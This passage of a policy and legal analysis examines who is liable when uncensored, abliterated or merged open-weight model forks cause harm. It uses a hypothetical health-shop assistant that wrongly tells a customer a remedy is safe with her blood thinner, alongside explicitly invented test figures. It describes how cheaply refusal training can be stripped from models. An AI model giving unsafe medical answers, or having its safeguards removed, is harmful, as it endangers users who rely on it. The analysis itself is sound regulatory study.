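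The researchers would also need to follow similar forks that stayed online, because interest in a model often fades when a newer one appears. If those forks lost 100 downloads a week over the same period, the takedown probably caused only 800 of the 900 lost downloads. $D$ would then be 180/800, or about 0.23. The researchers could find renamed copies by using file hashes for exact duplicates and weight comparisons for altered ones. They would still miss files that people shared privately, so the true value of $D$ could be higher.

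Hugging Face could run a fairer test than outsiders can. For forks that don't clearly break its rules, staff could choose at random which to gate or remove from search results first, then apply the same limits to the rest three months later. They should not delay action on plainly illegal material for the experiment. The company would need to publish results separately for small and large models and for originals and compressed copies. It should also report how many lawful users complained or applied for access.

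Researchers could study the effect of Civitai's ban because *Deepfakes on Demand* counted models before the ban took effect. They could repeat the count on Civitai, Hugging Face and newer sites, and use download records to check whether as many people downloaded the archived copies as the originals.

Downloads are still only a rough measure of harm. AI Forensics could repeat its week-long recording of requests after Hugging Face tightened its rules for Spaces, to see whether fewer people asked for abusive images. For language models, researchers could ask volunteers with no technical background to find a working replacement for a removed fork within an hour. If nearly all succeeded, even the argument about convenience would be weak. If most failed but experienced users succeeded, removal would mainly limit casual misuse, and hubs could weigh that benefit against the number of lawful users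 who also failed to find a replacement.

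## Who answers when a fork causes harm?

Taking a fork down doesn't compensate anyone it has already harmed. The easiest party to hold responsible is usually the company that offered the fork to customers, because the company chose the model and claimants can find it. The people who modified the model are much harder to hold responsible. New EU product liability rules largely exclude hobbyists who share software for free, and almost no fork maker meets the EU's test for taking on a model developer's duties. In the United States, most claims would depend on general negligence law that predates AI.

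### A bad answer from a shop's assistant

Suppose an online health shop in the EU launches a chat assistant in January 2027 that runs on the four-bit GGUF copy of Evenfall. A customer asks whether a herbal sleep remedy is safe to take with her blood thinner, and the assistant answers yes. She is later hospitalized and misses three weeks of work.

Her lawyer has to show that the assistant was unsafe and that its answer caused the injury. To sue anyone besides the shop, the lawyer also has to show where the fault came from. The shop's logs would contain the conversation and settings, and a hash would identify the exact model file. An expert could then put the same question 100 times to each model in the lineage. These results are invented:

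| Model | Answers that warned about the medicine |
|---|---|
| Tarn-8B-Instruct, the laboratory's original | 96 |
| Greyfox's uncensored fork | 58 |
| Plotmill's merge, before quantization | 31 |
| The redistributor's GGUF copy | 29 |

If the shop had used the laboratory's model, the customer would almost certainly have got a warning. Greyfox's training accounts for 38 points of the fall in warnings and plotmill's merge for another 27, while the last two points could be chance. But greyfox's fork still gave a warning more than half the time, so in a court that decides by what is more likely than not, greyfox could argue that the customer would probably have been fine without the merge. The expert also needs copies of every file, including any that their makers have since deleted.

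### The shop

The customer's best claim is under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. An assistant launched earlier falls under the older rules. A European Parliament summary gives the date as 9 December, but a correction published in May 2026 moved it by a day.

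Under the Directive, a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was careful. Software is a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the introductory text reproduced by Lexaris treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The shop built the assistant, so it probably counts as one. Its liability covers faulty components it chose to include, and it can't reduce what it owes the customer by blaming greyfox or by putting a disclaimer in its terms of service.

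A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given how the company presents it and who is likely to use it. A health shop should expect questions from people who take medicine. The customer has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the shop to hand over relevant evidence. If the shop refuses, the court presumes that the assistant was defective. If she shows that a defect or causal link is likely but technical complexity makes it too hard to prove, the court can presume that too. The shop can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

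The shop has two possible defences. The first is that the Directive excludes information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the older rules, that a newspaper wasn't a defective product just because it had printed a harmful health tip. The customer would reply that her complaint is about software that generated the answer, not about a text that somebody wrote. The second defence covers faults that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. That might help a company whose fork had a well-hidden backdoor, but it wouldn't help the shop, because asking a few dozen questions about medicines would have revealed the problem.

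If she wins, the customer can recover her lost earnings and other material losses, plus compensation for pain where national law allows it. The Directive covers injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so if the assistant had misstated the refund policy and only cost her money, she would need to rely on national contract or consumer law.

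In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about discounted fares. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay. The decision didn't depend on who had made the underlying model.

The shop also has duties under the EU's AI Act, although they would do little to help this customer. It must make clear that she is talking to an AI system. Stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as education and recruitment, start on 2 December 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). A school that uses a fork to grade pupils may have to follow them.

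### The laboratory

The laboratory trained Tarn on 15 trillion tokens, which makes it the provider of a general-purpose AI model under the AI Act. It needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. If it released Tarn under a free and open-source licence and doesn't charge for the model, it is exempt from most documentation duties. A licence that bans commercial use, or that requires large companies to get separate permission, doesn't qualify. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group only if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and Tarn's used less than a tenth of that.

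None of this compensates the customer, so she would again need to rely on the Product Liability Directive, which doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that gives away weights to attract paying customers may still be acting commercially.

The laboratory's best defence is that Tarn was safe when it was released and the fault came later, which the test results support. But a manufacturer can lose this defence if the fault came from a substantial modification within its "control", which includes authorising or consenting to somebody else's changes. An open licence gives everyone permission to modify the model, so the customer could argue that the laboratory authorised greyfox's changes. The laboratory would answer that permission to modify a model isn't approval of every result. It is unclear from the Directive's articles which argument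 is correct.

### The EU test for modifiers

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the AI Act doesn't settle who must comply after someone modifies a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) fill that gap by treating a modifier as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

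For many large language models, the number of operations used in training is roughly:

$$C\approx 6PD$$

Here $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. For Tarn, with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

$$6\times(8\times10^{9})\times(1.5\times10^{13})=7.2\times10^{23}$$

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. If greyfox fine-tuned the model on 100 million tokens, the calculation is:

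$$6\times(8\times10^{9})\times10^{8}=4.8\times10^{18}$$

Reaching the threshold would therefore take 5 trillion tokens, 50,000 times as many as greyfox's training used. At the speed and utilisation in one of the Commission's examples, greyfox's run would take about 2.7 hours on one H100 GPU. At $2 an hour, the run would cost a little over $5, and reaching the threshold would cost about $270,000.

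Abliteration uses even less compute. Finding the refusal direction mainly requires running the model on some prompts, with no training step, so it takes about $2PD$ operations. For 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each, that is 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 1/3,000 of greyfox's total.

When a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original model used, the Commission instead uses a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models that pose a systemic risk. Even the lower figure is almost 7,000 times what greyfox used.

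The rules are less clear for merges. Plotmill did no training, but when the Commission estimates a model's cumulative computing power, it includes the training behind all the weights that went into a merge. The part of the guidelines on modifiers doesn't specify whether the other parent's training counts as part of the modification. If that training counts, someone could become a provider by averaging two models' weights on a laptop.

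The compute test is easy to apply, but it is a poor measure of changes in safety. Someone who trained Tarn on 5 trillion tokens of harmless Finnish text would probably become a provider, while someone who removed every refusal with Heretic wouldn't. Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, notes that fine-tuning on a small dataset has quickly and materially changed what open-weight models can do. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test and says it may change its approach.

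A regulator could still argue that an edit that used little compute had significantly changed a model's systemic risk, because the guidelines call the one-third figure only indicative. The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes this argument harder to make, because it describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they exceed the one-third figure. Neither document is binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

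Even if greyfox became a provider, the customer would gain little. Greyfox's duties would cover only the modification, mainly documenting the change and the new training data. The guidelines also don't apply to liability law. The test therefore mostly determines who handles the documentation, though if the original model posed a systemic risk, the modifier would also have to assess and reduce the risks.

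The European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and plans to use its formal powers when those discussions don't work.

### Greyfox and plotmill

The Product Liability Directive has a different test for modifiers. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplies it commercially, counts as its manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. A $5 fine-tune could meet both conditions, since neither depends on the amount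 of computing power used.

The word "foresee" could have the strange effect of making modifiers harder to sue when the laboratory has been careful. Laboratories know that people remove refusals. If Tarn's risk assessment had predicted forks like greyfox's, greyfox could argue that the change was foreseen and therefore wasn't substantial.

A modifier also escapes liability by proving that the fault is in a part of the product the modification didn't affect. This rule makes sense for a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag, but it is hard to apply to a merge, which can change every weight in the file.

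These questions may never arise for greyfox and plotmill, because the Directive covers only commercial supply and both gave their models away as a hobby. The customer could still sue them for negligence under national law, but she would have to show that they owed her a duty of care and breached it. Plotmill could reply that Evenfall was for writing stories and that nobody should have used it to advise people about medicines.

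### The redistributor and the hub

The redistributor's conversion made little difference to the answers in this case. If quantization had removed most of the warnings, the redistributor might count as a modifier too. A commercial redistributor that changes nothing important could still be liable as a distributor if nobody can identify a responsible business in the EU and the redistributor doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the customer's request. Naming plotmill's account could be enough, although the Directive doesn't specify whether a pseudonym counts.

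The hub has more protection. The European Commission treats the person who uploads a model to a repository as its provider, not the company that runs the repository. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for illegal content that users store with it unless it knows about the content. Once it knows, it must quickly remove it or block access. Hosts must let people report illegal content electronically and must tell uploaders why their material was restricted. They have no general duty to search for illegal content.

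A report gives the host the necessary knowledge only if the illegality is clear without detailed legal examination. A report that Evenfall gave one bad answer about medicine probably wouldn't meet that standard, since publishing a model that makes mistakes isn't illegal in itself. A report about a model built to produce child sexual abuse images would be much stronger.

The Act also sets no fixed deadline for removal. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with new American and British rules that require platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours. It also criticises the EU for relying on victims to find and report the material.

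Under the Product Liability Directive, an online platform can be liable in the same way as a distributor, but only if it lets consumers buy from traders and appears to be supplying the product itself. A free download from greyfox's page is unlikely to meet these conditions.

### The customer

The customer asked an ordinary question, so she did nothing wrong. A court could reduce her compensation if she had ignored a clear instruction to check with a pharmacist. If she had instead used the assistant to plan a fraud, she would be the obvious person to sue, and a victim who sued anyone else would have to show that they should have prevented it.

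### If a company sells an uncensored model

A company that sells access to an uncensored model, as Abliteration.ai does, can't claim to be a hobbyist when the model is involved in harm. If the company puts its own name on the model, the Product Liability Directive treats it as the manufacturer, even if somebody else did the uncensoring. If the company is outside the EU, an importer or the company's authorised representative in the EU may also be liable.

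It is harder to say what would make the product defective. A customer who pays for a model that never refuses has a weak argument that its failure to refuse is a defect. Someone the customer injures has a better argument, because they never accepted the risk. But if the customer used the service for fraud, the victim's loss would be purely financial, so the Directive wouldn't cover it.

Evidence could also be hard to get, since Abliteration.ai keeps no prompts or answers by default. The Directive penalises companies that withhold evidence they have, which is different from never keeping any. A claimant would probably have to get the conversation from the wrongdoer's computer.

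### If the maker is an anonymous hobbyist

Someone who downloads greyfox's fork at home and follows its dangerous advice has no seller to sue. The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover greyfox because it exempts non-commercial open-source software and applies only to people who supply products commercially. Greyfox could lose this protection by charging for access. IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial.

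Someone suing for negligence would first have to find out who greyfox is, perhaps by asking a court to order the hub to disclose the account's details. The details may be only a throwaway email address. Even if the claimant identifies greyfox, a hobbyist may have no money or insurance. The Directive lets EU countries set up compensation schemes for people injured by defective products when nobody liable can pay, but it doesn't require them to.

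### The ban on nudification systems

The EU has a much stricter rule for sexual images. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans supplying an AI system that is intended to produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

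The ban also covers systems made for other purposes if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material "without requiring significant technical modification" and lack reasonable safeguards. A text-only model like Evenfall is probably outside the ban, even if it writes explicit stories, but an image-editing fork whose maker has removed its refusals could easily be covered.

How much the developer of the original image model must do depends on what counts as a significant modification. The regulation's introductory text lists refusal training among the safeguards. If a free tool can remove it in minutes, a regulator might decide that removing it is a minor modification the developer should have guarded against. If any editing of the weights counts as significant, most of the responsibility moves to the fork's maker. The regulation makes allowances for open-source releases in what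 it expects developers to do about reported misuse. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

The ban applies to AI systems. A file of weights on a hub may be only a model, but an app that runs the model in a browser is clearly a system. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover misuse of open-weight models too. Private use of a nudification tool is mostly a matter for criminal law, because the AI Act's rules for users don't apply to personal, non-professional activity.

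### Claims in the United States

An American customer would probably start with a negligence claim, which falls mainly under state law. She would have to prove that the shop owed her a duty of reasonable care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused her injury. The breach looks easy to show if the shop chose a merged model with an uncensored parent to give health advice and never tested it. A shop that had compared the fork with the official model, fixed the problems it found and kept records would have a much stronger defense.

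The laboratory would be harder to hold liable. It would argue that greyfox's deliberate changes and the shop's careless choice came between its release and the injury. The customer would answer that both were foreseeable. Her argument would be stronger if the laboratory knew that people could cheaply remove the safeguards from a very dangerous model, and weaker for an ordinary 8-billion-weight chatbot.

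How much legal protection hubs have is unsettled. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A hub would say that greyfox provided the weights and the hub only stored them. A claimant could argue that weights are more like a product than a post on a message board. The hub's position would be weaker if it ran the model on its own machines, because it would have helped produce the harmful answer.

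AI-specific rules add little in a case like this. Chae and colleagues note that California's law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold well over 100 times what Tarn used. 商傳媒 reports that the Trump administration's voluntary framework for safety checks before release doesn't cover open-source models.

Congress could change this. The news site Transformer reported in December 2026 that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A court applying such a rule would have to decide whether Evenfall was still the laboratory's model after three strangers had changed it.

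### Do licence terms bind later users?

Suppose Tarn's licence prohibits medical advice. Greyfox accepted the terms before downloading the model, but the shop got its copy from the redistributor and never saw them. Whether the restriction binds the shop depends partly on whether it works through copyright or contract.

A copyright licence doesn't need the user's agreement, because anyone who copies a protected work without permission infringes the copyright. The user therefore has to rely on the licence and follow its conditions. American courts have enforced the conditions of open-source software licences on this basis, including in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). But courts haven't settled whether copyright protects model weights at all. Chae and colleagues doubt that it does, since copyright requires a human author and a training program sets the weights.

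If copyright doesn't protect the weights, the laboratory has to rely on contract, which normally binds only people who agreed to it. American courts have been reluctant to enforce terms behind a link that a user had no reason to notice. The shop could therefore argue that it never accepted a usage policy published on the laboratory's website. If a hub makes every visitor click to accept the terms, the laboratory has a stronger case, but only against people who download from that page.

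The label can also contradict the restriction. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache-2.0 grants permission too broad to allow a separate list of prohibited uses. If greyfox had put an Apache label on the fork, the shop could say it had relied on that label. This wouldn't necessarily defeat the laboratory's claim, because greyfox can't grant rights that greyfox doesn't have.

If copyright protects weights, missing licence documents become a bigger problem. Jewitt and colleagues warn that someone who redistributes a model without the required licence text and notices may have no legal permission to do so. In their audit, even when a model came with the proper documents, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the copyright notice. Many businesses would therefore be better off if courts ruled that copyright doesn't cover weights, but laboratories would lose their best way of enforcing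 safety restrictions.

The customer couldn't claim compensation under the licence in either case, because the right to enforce its terms normally belongs to the laboratory. The terms could still help her as evidence, because a shop that ignored a clear warning against medical use would find it hard to show that it had been careful.

### Where responsibility should fall

Hadley would hold laboratories responsible first because they can act before release, have the most money and expertise, and are easy to identify when everyone further down the chain is anonymous. If they had to pay for harm from forks, they would have a reason to develop refusals that are harder to remove. But Tarn warned the customer 96 times out of 100, and it seems unfair to make the laboratory pay for what other people did to Tarn. It would be fairer to require the tests Hadley proposes of how easily safeguards can be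 removed, because laboratories control whether they run them.

Holding modifiers responsible fits the facts better in this case, because greyfox and plotmill caused nearly all of the drop and know what they changed. But such a rule would mostly catch honest people who publish under their own names, including those who try to make models safer and accidentally weaken something else. Others would switch to pseudonyms if they weren't already using them. A duty to publish a short model card would be easier for hobbyists to meet.

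The deploying company knows what it will use the fork for and can test it for that purpose. It can also buy insurance, and because it can choose another model, makers are under pressure to document their work. But a small company is unlikely to find a hidden backdoor, and it probably can't recover its losses from an anonymous maker. The rule also doesn't help people harmed by a fork running on somebody's laptop.

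Shultz and colleagues would extend duties to app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Much of this material is on small, often offshore sites that regulators struggle to reach directly, which is a good reason to involve intermediaries when the content is plainly abusive. The argument is less persuasive for general-purpose forks, because a payment company cannot judge whether a language model is safe enough for a particular customer.

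When a company deploys a fork commercially, it makes most sense to hold that company liable first. An injured customer shouldn't have to investigate three pseudonymous accounts before anyone pays her hospital costs. The company should be able to recover money from a commercial supplier that misdescribed the model. Harm from forks that people run privately needs other measures, including criminal law for people who misuse them and testing before release for the most dangerous models.

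### What a test case or new rule would have to decide

A European court hearing the shop's case would first have to decide whether a harmful answer makes the software defective or is only information. If the customer also sued the laboratory, the court would have to decide whether releasing a model under an open licence amounts to consent to every later modification. If it does, laboratories could face claims over forks they had never heard of, while a narrower reading would often leave the deploying company to pay alone.

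The court would also have to draw the line between a hobby and a business. Some makers accept donations, promote paid services or publish free models to attract work. Some laboratories release weights for free to win customers for their cloud services. A rule that depends on commercial activity needs to specify how much of this is enough for the rule to apply.

In the United States, the most useful court case would involve a hub that stored a harmful fork but didn't run it, because it would test whether Section 230 covers weights. A case about a model running on the hub's own machines would leave that question open.

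Lawmakers could settle the modifier question more directly by replacing or supplementing the compute threshold with a test of behaviour. For example, a commercial modifier could take on extra duties if its fork complied with harmful requests at least 20 percentage points more often than the original model on a standard set of prompts. The rule would have to specify the prompts, the settings and who scores the responses. It would also need an exception for approved uses such as court translation or security testing.

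Deploying companies need to know how much testing counts as reasonable care. A workable minimum would be to test the fork side by side with the official model, as the school did, and to keep the results, the file's hash and the conversation logs. It is harder to decide whether a company that did all this and still missed a fault should pay the customer.
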